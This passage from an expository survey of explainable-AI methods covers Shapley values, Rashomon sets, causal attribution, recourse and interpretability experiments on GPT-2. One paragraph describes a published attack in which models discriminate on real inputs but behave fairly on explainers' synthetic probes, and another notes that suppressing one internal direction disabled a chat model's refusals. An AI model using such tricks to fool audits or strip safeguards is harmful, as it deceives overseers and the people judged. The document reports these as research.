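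The reason to favor the data is that people often want to know what information the scores carry. Suppose Z marked membership of a protected group instead of a phone contract. The value of 0 would correctly show that the model doesn't use group membership, but it could reassure an auditor even though everyone with Z = 0 gets the lowest score. The value of −1/12 would point to the connection between group and score, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses group membership itself or something correlated with it. An auditor can avoid both problems by comparing the groups' scores directly and then checking which features the model uses.

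For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend the correlation-breaking version by default. They would also discuss the other version when a correlation is built into the data, for example because one column is calculated from another.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to breaking correlations is that it forces the model to extrapolate. To separate J from Z, the calculation runs the model on applicants who have a job but no phone contract, or the reverse, and the training data contain no such applicants.

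This does no harm as long as the model ignores Z, but training cannot guarantee that it will. Suppose another model computes J × D and adds 4 points for anyone with a job and no phone contract. A third computes Z × D. All three give every real applicant the same score, so no amount of data from this population could show that one is better. The table gives the Shapley values for the same rejected applicant.

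| Model | Correlation-breaking values for J, D, Z | Correlation-respecting values for J, D, Z |
|---|---|---|
| J × D | −1/8, −1/8, 0 | −1/12, −1/12, −1/12 |
| J × D + 4J(1 − Z) | −9/8, −1/8, +1 | −1/12, −1/12, −1/12 |
| Z × D | 0, −1/8, −1/8 | −1/12, −1/12, −1/12 |

In the second row, a bonus that nobody has ever received dominates the explanation. A bonus of 400 points would raise the phone contract's value to +100. The correlation-respecting values stay the same because the three models give the same prediction for every real person.

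Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. A lender explaining last year's decisions has no reason to mention the bonus, but an engineer would want to know about it. An employed applicant may one day cancel a phone contract, and the engineer would get no warning from the correlation-respecting values.

Dishonest developers can also exploit extrapolation. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination. Keeping the probes realistic would block this attack, but it requires an estimate of which values occur together. That was easy for J and Z, but it becomes very hard with many features. Researchers have tried simple statistical approximations and generative models, which produce realistic data, but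 they then have to check that this second model is accurate too.

### Equally accurate models

The three lending models belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. Formally, it is

R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where L is a model's average error, f* is the best available model and ε is the extra error someone is willing to tolerate. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Here, correlation-breaking values would tell an applicant rejected by J × D that employment counted and the phone contract did not, and would tell an applicant rejected by Z × D the opposite. Both explanations are correct for the model that made the decision.

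The differences can be mild when features are independent. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features, trained five kinds of model and compared their SHAP values. All five models ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second. Two models reversed the order of the remaining two features, whose true values were almost equal (24 and 25). Li argues that the divergence can only grow in more complex cases, but a single linear simulation doesn't establish that.

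*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a March 2026 preprint by Thackshanaramana B, reports much larger differences on real data. It covers 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Two models of the same type, such as two tree models, tended to agree well, while a tree model and a linear one often did not.

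The proposed reason is that linear and tree models can represent different relationships. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the values of the other features. A tree model can learn that experience counts for more when combined with education, and its SHAP values then depend on the combination. The preprint includes a proof that, under stated assumptions, this gap persists however much data the models receive.

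Two models count as making "the same prediction" here if they assign the same class, even if one estimates a defendant's risk at 51% and the other at 99%. Their explanations should differ in that case, so some of the 35.4% may reflect differences in estimated risk.

Thackshanaramana B also argues that tree models will converge on the same explanations as the data grow, because they converge on the same function. The phone contract is a counterexample for correlation-breaking values. Small decision trees can represent both J × D and Z × D exactly, and if J always equals Z in the data, the two functions fit equally well however much data there is.

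Disagreement also affects claims about how stable a model's explanations are. For their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They measured stability as the overlap between the heatmaps from an early and a late stage of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted areas are identical. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are two ways of making heatmaps from gradients inside a network.

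| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. In their results, the ranking also depends on the stability measure, so a claim about stability has to specify the measure as well as the model and the method. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap but the lowest correlation between its early and late heatmaps, at 0.220 compared with 0.403 for ResNet50V2.

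High stability isn't necessarily good in this experiment. The researchers kept most of each network fixed in the early stage and let more of it change later, so an accurate heatmap might have to change too.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that conflicts between equally good models set a mathematical limit on feature rankings. They define three properties for rankings by overall importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order of the model's own scores, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This meaning of "complete" differs from the one in which scores add up to the model's output.

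The theorem is that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two models score some pair of features in opposite orders. J and Z illustrate the proof. J × D scores J higher, and Z × D scores Z higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say J. If the ranking is stable, it also puts J first for Z × D, so it isn't faithful to that model.

This is a choice among three properties only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses the model's order. Caraker and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a faithful ranking must put J above Z whenever the model's score for J is higher, so even a tie would be unfaithful to both models. Faithfulness and stability then conflict whether or not the ranking is complete, so giving up completeness doesn't help.

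In their summary, Caraker and colleagues compare ranking two collinear (strongly correlated) features to a coin toss. This is accurate if the features are interchangeable. Each then ranks first in half of the retrained models, so two independent models disagree half the time, and Caraker and colleagues measured 48% disagreement on a breast cancer dataset. They also apply the comparison to income and debt-to-income ratio, which they say are typically correlated at 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data, but the correlation alone doesn't justify this. If repayment depended mostly on the debt ratio, most well-trained models would rank it first.

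Their numerical predictions are rough. For gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence, they derive that the leading feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its twin's, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.26. In their experiments, it was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. They call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction. They expect the imbalance to shrink in large random forests, whose trees train independently.

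The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and report that this exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that real training satisfies them. The central theorem is secure because it needs only the conflicting pair of models. The researchers also report that 68% of 77 public datasets show unstable rankings, but others would need to repeat the survey to confirm this.

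That figure and Thackshanaramana B's finding that models of the same type agree well can both be right, because they measure different things. If two models rank ten features identically except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the rank correlation is still 0.99. But the swap matters a great deal if the pair is at the top and the lender has to name the main reason for a rejection.

### Telling different questions from real instability

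Sarpong and Commey argue that many of the conflicts described as the disagreement problem are to be expected. They think a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, path and altered inputs. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. Most of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons don't meet this condition, so their results mainly show how much the quantities computed by the methods differ. This is still useful to know because most of their interviewees expected the top features to match.

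The reply is slightly overstated, because two different quantities can be informative together. For the earlier function that rises and then stays flat, a gradient of 0 and an integrated-gradients score of 1 together show that the output rose between the baseline and the input but is flat at the input. In a linear model, the integrated-gradients score always equals the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, so a score that differs from this product is evidence of a curve or an interaction.

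For two methods that disagree about one prediction, Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way. One may be explaining a probability and the other the score from which the model calculates it, or one may score pixels and the other whole regions.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features. This step would explain the conflict between 0 and −1/12 for the phone contract.
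3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or smaller steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no difference.

If LIME gives different top features across repeated runs with identical settings, the third step will reveal real instability, and using more samples may fix it.

A disagreement that reaches the fourth step can still be a difference of definition. Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagreed about the earlier model that returns the smaller of two inputs, even though both were computed exactly for the same output and baseline. They used different paths from the baseline to the case. The protocol's steps don't mention the path, although the principle behind them does.

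Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist includes the path. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. The next four cover how the method treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error, including random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a test of whether the explanation depends on the model at all, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

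No checklist item covers whether an equally accurate model would have produced a different explanation, so a lender could complete the whole checklist for J × D without discovering Z × D. To find out, the lender would have to retrain the model with other random seeds, or train a different type of model, and compare the explanations.

### Whether averaging helps

Averaging helps when the explanations are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, the average of ten runs of a sampling method with identical settings is usually more accurate than a single run.

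Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages absolute SHAP values over independently trained models and treats two features as tied when their scores are too close to separate. The resulting ranking describes the set of models rather than any single one. The researchers say that 25 models bring the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. They calculate the smallest sufficient number of models as 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is how much that gap varies between models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is 0 and adding models will not separate them.

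Suppose half the lender's training runs produce J × D and half produce Z × D. For the rejected applicant, the average absolute values are 1/16 for the job, 1/16 for the phone contract and 1/8 for debt. These averages fairly summarize what the lender's training tends to produce, but they are wrong as a reason for this rejection if the lender used J × D, because the phone contract then played no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues also distinguish explaining one model from explaining a class of models, and they intend DASH for explaining a class.

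Li also recommends combining many explanations, but defines a faithful explanation as one close to the true relationships in the data. An explanation could meet that standard and still misdescribe a model that learned those relationships wrongly.

Averaging different methods on a single model is harder to justify. For the earlier model 3a + b, averaging the gradients (3 and 1) with gradient × input (3 and 6) gives 3 and 3.5. The 3.5 matches neither the slope for b (1) nor the amount b adds to the output (6). Elangovan and Ting object to such combinations because they hide how much a result depends on the method, which they think hospitals should know before choosing a model.

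Another approach is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more closely. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't include, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks still beat a linear model.

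The researchers suspect that the penalty works by making the network closer to linear around each case. If so, a slope measured at the case also describes a wider range of inputs, which benefits users. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement between methods does not alone make a model more interpretable. Such agreement also wouldn't protect the rejected applicant from the phone contract, since two methods can agree perfectly about Z × D while another lender's equally accurate model uses J × D.

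## Explanation and causation

Suppose a lender uses Z × D, the model that relies on a phone contract instead of a steady job, and rejects an applicant who has no debt and no phone contract. An explanation that attributes the rejection to the missing contract is correct, because the lender would approve the loan if the applicant signed up for one. But a phone contract brings in no money, so signing up would not make the applicant more likely to repay.

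"Why was I rejected?" can stand for three causal questions:

- What in the model produced this score?
- What in the world makes people repay or miss payments?
- What would happen if the applicant did something differently?

Here the answers are the missing contract, a steady income among other things, and approval without any better chance of repaying.

Analysts usually answer the questions about the world and about action with a structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on a noise term for everything left out. To predict the effect of an action, an analyst replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and recalculates every variable that depends on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X is x. For example, a low barometer reading predicts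 rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't change the weather.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues discussed the best-known medical example in 2015. Models trained on pneumonia patients' records had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. Doctors considered asthma dangerous in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

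A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. On an ordinary ward, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma would die, compared with 15% of those with asthma. Intensive care would lower the 15% to 6%. Every patient with asthma gets intensive care, nobody else does, and the two groups are otherwise alike.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the asthma field affect the model's prediction? | It lowers the predicted risk by 4 points, from 10% to 6% |
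| How does asthma affect the risk if the care stays the same? | It raises the risk by 5 points, from 10% to 15% |
| What would happen if a patient with asthma moved from intensive care to the ward? | The risk would rise by 9 points, from 6% to 15% |

The model predicts deaths accurately as long as doctors treat patients this way. If a hospital used the model's predictions to decide who needs less care, it would take away the treatment that made those predictions accurate.

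"Asthma lowers the risk" is correct under one causal interpretation. In this hospital, having asthma leads to intensive care, and the total effect of asthma, including that care, is to lower the risk by 4 points. A causal claim therefore has to specify what is held fixed, and an attribution for the asthma field doesn't include that information.

A more faithful explanation method would not help, because the model does treat asthma as a sign of low risk. A readable model isn't enough either. The one Caruana and colleagues used made the asthma pattern easy to spot, but doctors needed to know about the hospital's practice to understand what caused the pattern. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) argues more generally in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that even a fully transparent prediction model shows only how it uses correlations.

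### A useful feature that causes nothing

In the asthma case, the feature affects the outcome, but a model can also depend on a feature that neither affects the outcome nor correlates with it.

Suppose a cook wants to know the weight, y, of the flour in a jar that weighs h. The scale reads x₁ = y + h for the full jar and x₂ = h for the empty one. The jar's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, so x₂ alone cannot help predict y. The perfect predictor is x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a coefficient of −1. The model uses x₂ only to remove the jar's weight from x₁, so the negative coefficient does not mean that a heavier jar reduces the amount of flour. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

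Whether x₂ is "important" depends on the definition. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) organises the definitions by what each counts as irrelevant. The definitions give these results for the jar.

| Kind of relevance | A feature is irrelevant if | x₁ (full jar) | x₂ (empty jar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, marginal | On its own, it carries no information about the outcome | Relevant | Irrelevant |
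| Statistical, conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | Relevant | Relevant |
| Predictive | The best achievable predictions are no worse without it | Relevant | Relevant |
| Functional | The model's output does not depend on it | Relevant | Relevant |
| Causal | Setting it to another value would not change the outcome | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The predictive row can be checked by assuming that the weights of flour and jar are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The mean squared error is then 0 with both readings, 1/2 with x₁ alone, and 1 with x₂ alone, the same as with no features. The causal row applies to both readings because pressing down on the scale raises a reading without adding flour.

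The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real cause. Suppose training raises people's income, and income alone determines whether they repay their loans. A model that already uses income would predict no better with a record of training, so training is irrelevant in both the conditional and the predictive sense. But training is still a cause of repayment, and a government that wanted fewer defaults might do well to fund it.

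Raskutti and colleagues also prove when two kinds of relevance coincide. In the most useful case, an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, and the feature then carries information about the outcome exactly when changing it would change the outcome. This is why a randomised trial can support a causal claim that hospital records cannot. Conditional and predictive relevance coincide if the class of models is rich enough. Linear models may not be, because they may need a separate column for income squared even though it contains no information beyond income itself.

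The researchers tested the distinctions on ten kinds of artificial data, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. In most cases they gave the explanation methods the true prediction function, so that training errors would not affect the results. In one kind of data, a hidden common cause linked the features to the outcome. All six structured features were relevant in every sense except the causal one, so even a correct list of the features the prediction function used would have been wrong about all six if read as a list of causes.

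Another kind contained chains in which one feature produced the next, and only the last directly affected the outcome. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up a model's accuracy, assigned importance to the earlier features. MinSHAP, which takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, assigned them none. Raskutti and colleagues consider this a flaw in SAGE. That is fair if the aim is to find features a model could do without, but someone who wants to change the outcome would benefit from knowing about the earlier features, because they are real causes.

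### How published studies describe attributions

Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This is right about causes in the world but too strong about causes of the model's output, because changing an input and running the model again is an intervention, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change.

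Medical papers handle the difference between explanation and causation in several ways. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* describes Shapley values as an established method for "quantifying causal effects", but later warns that they do not necessarily predict what treatment will change, because treatment can alter several variables at once and patients compensate. The description is not simply a mistake, because the paper uses Shapley values with what it presents as a causal model, but it would be wrong for an ordinary prediction model.

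*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* studies malignant and benign nodules and reports average SHAP values as a "patient-specific causal effect". The causal interpretation rests on the assumption that the hidden sources it extracts from clinical data are causes, because SHAP only describes how a model uses those sources. The study also compares its top 20 inferred causes with a reference list. This is better evidence than the SHAP values alone, but agreement with the list does not confirm the size of any effect.

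*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP "does not infer causality", but does so in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". A reader who skims the headings will wrongly conclude that SHAP does infer causality.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is not evidence that improving embryo quality would raise the chance of a live birth, because the data are observational and several predictors are correlated.

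These papers show that a disclaimer and a causal phrase can appear in the same paper, so counting disclaimers would be a poor way to measure how researchers interpret their results. There are too few papers here to establish how common each reading is.

### Changing the formula and changing the world

Advice to a loan applicant has to combine the lender's formula with facts about the applicant's life. Suppose the lender adds income to savings and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 scores 6. If income changes in the formula and savings stay fixed, the applicant needs 4 more in income, because 8 + 2 = 10.

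Suppose this applicant saves half of any income, so that savings = income/2. Earning d more raises savings by d/2 and the score by 1.5d. The applicant reaches a score of 10 when d = 4/1.5, or about 2.67, which gives an income of 6.67 and savings of 3.33. The increase of 4 that the lender advised is 50% larger than necessary.

The formula can also understate the raise an applicant needs. If the score were income minus debt, and the applicant had to borrow half of the raise to buy a car in order to get a better-paid job, a raise of 4 would improve the score by only 2. An applicant who got the raise the formula called for would still fall short.

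The direction of causation also matters. A gift of 4 would increase this applicant's savings from 2 to 6 and the score to 10, but income would stay at 4, because in this example income produces savings and not the reverse. If income and savings were correlated only because wealthy families provide both, a raise alone would not change savings. The data could look the same whether income produces savings or family wealth produces both.

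When the question is about an individual, an analyst also has to hold fixed whatever is particular to that person. Suppose savings = income/2 + u, where u stands for everything else that affects savings. A second applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 3, so u is 1. The analyst keeps u at 1, raises income, and recalculates savings. This applicant's income and savings add up to 7, and a raise of only 2 is needed, which brings income to 6 and savings to 4. Researchers call working out u abduction, changing income action, and recalculating prediction.

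Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that recourse should be an intervention of this kind instead of a search for the nearest approved applicant. Karimi (2026) later summarised the idea in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, using the example of advice to get a higher degree. Studying takes years and affects later salary, so a person who returns with the degree is also older and has a different income.

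Zapata Gonzalez builds the calculation into the model. An analyst draws a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and fits a small readable model for each variable using only its direct causes. To evaluate an action, the analyst fixes one variable and passes the change along the arrows. Zapata Gonzalez reports competitive performance in prediction and what-if analysis, but accepts that in practice nobody can confirm that a causal graph is exactly right. He argues for using one anyway because it makes the assumptions visible.

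Changing one field and holding the rest fixed is still the right procedure for contesting a decision, as when an applicant suspects age discrimination. Holding the other fields fixed is a problem only when the result is used as advice.

Causal recourse also needs a stated outcome. The applicant who took out a phone contract got the loan, so the recourse worked, but the applicant was no more likely to repay it. If the aim is to help people repay, the analyst needs a causal model of repayment as well as of the features on the form.

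### Responding to a concept and using it

Causes inside the model should be easier to find, because engineers know every equation in a network, can set any internal number to any value, and can repeat the run as often as they like. But millions of numbers are difficult to describe in terms a person can understand. Researchers often look for an internal unit that responds to a familiar concept, such as a face or a name, and conclude that the network uses that concept.

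Freiesleben and König list as a misconception the belief that deep networks learn human concepts by accident. To see what is wrong with the inference, suppose a small network copies J, the steady job, into two internal units, u₁ and u₂, and then computes the score as u₂ × D. Both units respond perfectly to having a job, so no amount of data about when they respond could distinguish them. But deleting u₂ changes the score, while deleting u₁ changes nothing, because no later step uses it.

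Deleting units can also mislead. If the network instead multiplied D by the larger of u₁ and u₂, deleting either unit alone would change nothing, even though together they carry all of the network's information about jobs. The result also depends on how a unit is deleted. In the original network, setting u₂ to 0 lowers a successful applicant's score by 1, while setting it to its average of 1/2 lowers the score by 1/2.

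Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran this sort of test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. It got every test sentence right.

In one activation patching experiment, the researcher ran the model on two sentences that differed only in their names, copied one internal value from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted towards the first run's answer. Copying the output of one component, an attention head in layer 9, shifted it by 1.02 times the full gap between the two runs. This matched a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found earlier.

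Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Some of these features responded very strongly to one name. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits (the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. The features therefore had a real effect on the expected name, but when Munigety removed fifteen of them together, the model still answered 98% of the sentences correctly.

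The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's internal numbers at that point, compared with 99.7% for the full list. Other features could therefore also have carried information about the names, as in the network with two copies of J. Features that responded more selectively to their names tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If that figure comes from the same fifteen features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.1.

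When Munigety reworded the sentences, the attention head kept almost all of its effect (0.96). The name features still responded to their names but affected the answer much less. A monitor that recorded only when the features were active would have missed this change.

Munigety argues that partial causal roles like these are typical of real language models. One small model and one task cannot establish that, and the work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. By contrast, in earlier work that Munigety describes, suppressing one direction in a chat model's internal numbers stopped it from refusing harmful requests. How much a single feature matters seems to depend on the behaviour.

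Given these results, Freiesleben and König's objection is half right. Nobody trained GPT-2 to have a feature for each name, yet an autoencoder found features that match names very closely, so networks can learn to represent things that people have words for. But such a feature may not have the effect a person would expect. Checking this requires an intervention, and interventions rest on their own assumptions, such as the choice between 0 and the average in the small network.

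*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It includes an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample, so the audit cannot show how often researchers leave these assumptions out.

### Whether a causal model is the missing ground truth

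Many critics of XAI think its disputes persist because explanations have no ground truth. Karimi argues that they have one, the causal model of the system in question, and that researchers disagree because they have hardly tried to find it. He supports this with a theorem about six questions:

- what explains the distribution of the data, and what factors generate it
- how the model turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work
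- why the model made a particular decision, and why the decision would differ if the input had been different

The argument runs as follows:

1. An answer is accurate and complete if it coincides exactly with what the true structural causal model predicts.
2. Any two different causal models under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions.
3. The true causal model therefore answers all six correctly, and every other causal model gets at least one wrong.

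Karimi concludes that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for XAI. But the definition in step 1 already makes it sufficient, since the model's answers match its own predictions. Necessity follows just as directly, because a different model must give a different answer somewhere (step 2), and a different answer is incorrect (step 1).

The same proof would work for almost anything. For example, someone could define a correct answer as one that matches a table of exact Shapley values and point out that two different tables must differ in at least one entry. It would follow that Shapley values are necessary and sufficient for XAI.

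Step 2 is also a real restriction. Take savings = income/2 + u and savings = income/2 − u, where u is distributed symmetrically around zero. The equations differ, but they give the same predictions about savings for every observation, intervention and counterfactual. The theorem needs an assumption that excludes such pairs.

Karimi anticipates the charge that the theorem is a tautology and replies that it sets an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error any classifier could achieve and which researchers can only approximate. The comparison is helpful, but it works for classifiers because people already agree that a classifier should make few errors. They disagree about whether an explanation should always agree with a causal model, and the theorem cannot settle that dispute.

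Karimi's position is much stronger for some questions than for others. The question of what would happen if an applicant earned more is causal under any definition, and an answer that ignores the effect on savings is wrong. A hospital also needs causal knowledge before it can use the pneumonia model to assign care. An auditor, however, doesn't need a causal model to compare how often two groups are wrongly rejected. Karimi accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the amount of causal knowledge needed depends on the user's objective.

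The theorem also refers to one true causal model, but at least two are involved. Karimi himself assigns questions about the data to a causal model of the world, and questions about internal mechanisms to a causal model of the AI system. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a network computes J × D does not need a causal model of employment.

One causal model would not lead to one explanation method either. In the income and savings example, the formula and the causal relationship are fully known. One more unit of income adds 1 to the score if savings stay fixed and 1.5 if they respond, while the smallest sufficient raise is 2.67. All three numbers come from the same causal model, and the user still has to choose between them. Karimi agrees that there is no single correct set of variables, and that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not be useful as an explanation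 until someone translated it into concepts people understand.

The causal model is also hard to find, because data often fit several causal graphs equally well and hidden common causes can make the wrong one look right. Karimi admits that he is exchanging one hard problem for another, but argues that an explicit causal target would at least let researchers measure progress. This argument is persuasive wherever researchers can check the answer by experiment.

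### Causal versions of Shapley values

Researchers who agree on a causal graph can still choose among different versions of Shapley values. The same applicant, with an income of 4 and savings of 2, has a score of 6 when the score is again income plus savings. If savings are always half of income and the average applicant has an income of 8 and savings of 4, the average applicant scores 12. Every version has to divide the gap of −6 between the two features.

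| Version | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation-breaking | −4 | −2 |
| Correlation-respecting | −3 | −3 |
| Causal, if income produces savings | −5 | −1 |
| Causal, if savings produce income | −2 | −4 |
| Causal, if a hidden factor produces both | −4 | −2 |
| Asymmetric, if income produces savings | −6 | 0 |

The causal version, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces "the expected output once these features are known" with "the expected output if somebody set these features". If income produces savings, setting income to 4 also lowers savings to 2, and the score falls from 12 to 6. If somebody has already set savings to 2, lowering income to 4 reduces the score from 10 to 6. Income's contribution is the average of these two changes, −6 and −4, which is −5.

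The three causal rows use the same data and lending formula, so the differences come entirely from the assumed graph. An analyst who has the causal direction wrong cannot detect the error from the calculation.

The asymmetric version, by Frye and colleagues, reveals causes before their effects, so it assigns all the credit to income. It uses the same graph as the first causal row but gives different numbers. *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, which applies causal Shapley values, likewise notes that the different versions and their assumptions make Shapley explanations less "unique" than their popularity suggests.

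A causal Shapley value of zero can also mislead. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero if its setting never matters, but the reverse does not hold, because contributions can cancel here too. Suppose the score is income minus four times debt, and debt is always half of income. Lowering income from 8 to 4 also halves the debt, which raises the score by 4. If the debt is already fixed, the same change lowers the score by 4. Income gets a value of zero because the two effects cancel, although it matters in both situations.

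Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address a different problem, the one with the jar. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Without noise, a reading of 129 is what a healthy patient would have after 110 grams, or a diabetic one after 10 grams. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. Someone could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

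The cause is what statisticians call collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both affect the glucose reading, and fixing a common effect creates an association between its causes. In Martin and Haufe's method, the analyst observes the feature under study but sets the other features by intervention:

importance of Xⱼ given S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The method then averages over the sets S with the usual Shapley weights. If somebody sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that every feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph gets a score of zero. Breakfast still counts as context for glucose because it makes the glucose reading more informative.

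In a second artificial example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, while the new method gave the expected sign. On real measurements of eight proteins, the new method gave the protein PKC a slightly positive relevance, where the ordinary values were mixed or negative. That result agrees with PKC's association when considered alone, but the experiment had no independent way to check it.

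Looking at each feature alone would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a product of two 0/1 features, but the example doesn't quite work because, in the lender's J × D, learning that J is 0 already lowers the expected score from 1/4 to 0. A better example is an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads, because the two coins together determine the outcome but neither is informative alone.

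Breakfast's score of zero would mislead an engineer, because the best model does use breakfast and would predict worse without it. The method isn't a guide to action either, because it gives glucose a positive score even though glucose is an effect of diabetes and changing the reading would not cure the disease. Different versions suit different questions about the same patient. Another version, do-Shapley by Jung and colleagues, measures how the outcome responds when somebody sets the features, and it gives zero to both breakfast and glucose.

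All of these causal versions need more knowledge than ordinary SHAP. Martin and Haufe assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in it. Algorithms can sometimes recover the graph from data, for instance when all relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, but constructing it generally takes expert knowledge. The calculation also requires two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A causal graph also needs variables that mean the same thing in every case, as income does. Pixels don't meet this requirement, because the same pixel can show part of a dog in one photograph and the sky in another.

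## Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the lender using Z × D tells an applicant with no job, no debt and no phone contract, "We rejected you because you have no phone contract." The applicant will probably take this for a clerical error. "We rejected you because you have no steady job" sounds far more sensible, but the model doesn't use the job field.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that most papers on explaining NLP systems do not specify which of the two they evaluate, and that some treat them as the same.

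### One case for each combination

The lender's two models give an example of every combination. The first row is about an applicant who has a job but is in debt, and the other rows are about the applicant who has neither a job nor a phone contract.

| Model | Explanation of the rejection | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| J × D | "You are in debt" | Yes | Yes |
| Z × D | "You have no steady job" | Yes | No |
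| Z × D | "You have no phone contract" | No | Yes |
| Z × D | "Your surname begins with M" | No | No |

In the third row, the explanation looks absurd because the model is faulty. This happened with the newsgroup classifier, where LIME's list of words from message headers exposed the fault.

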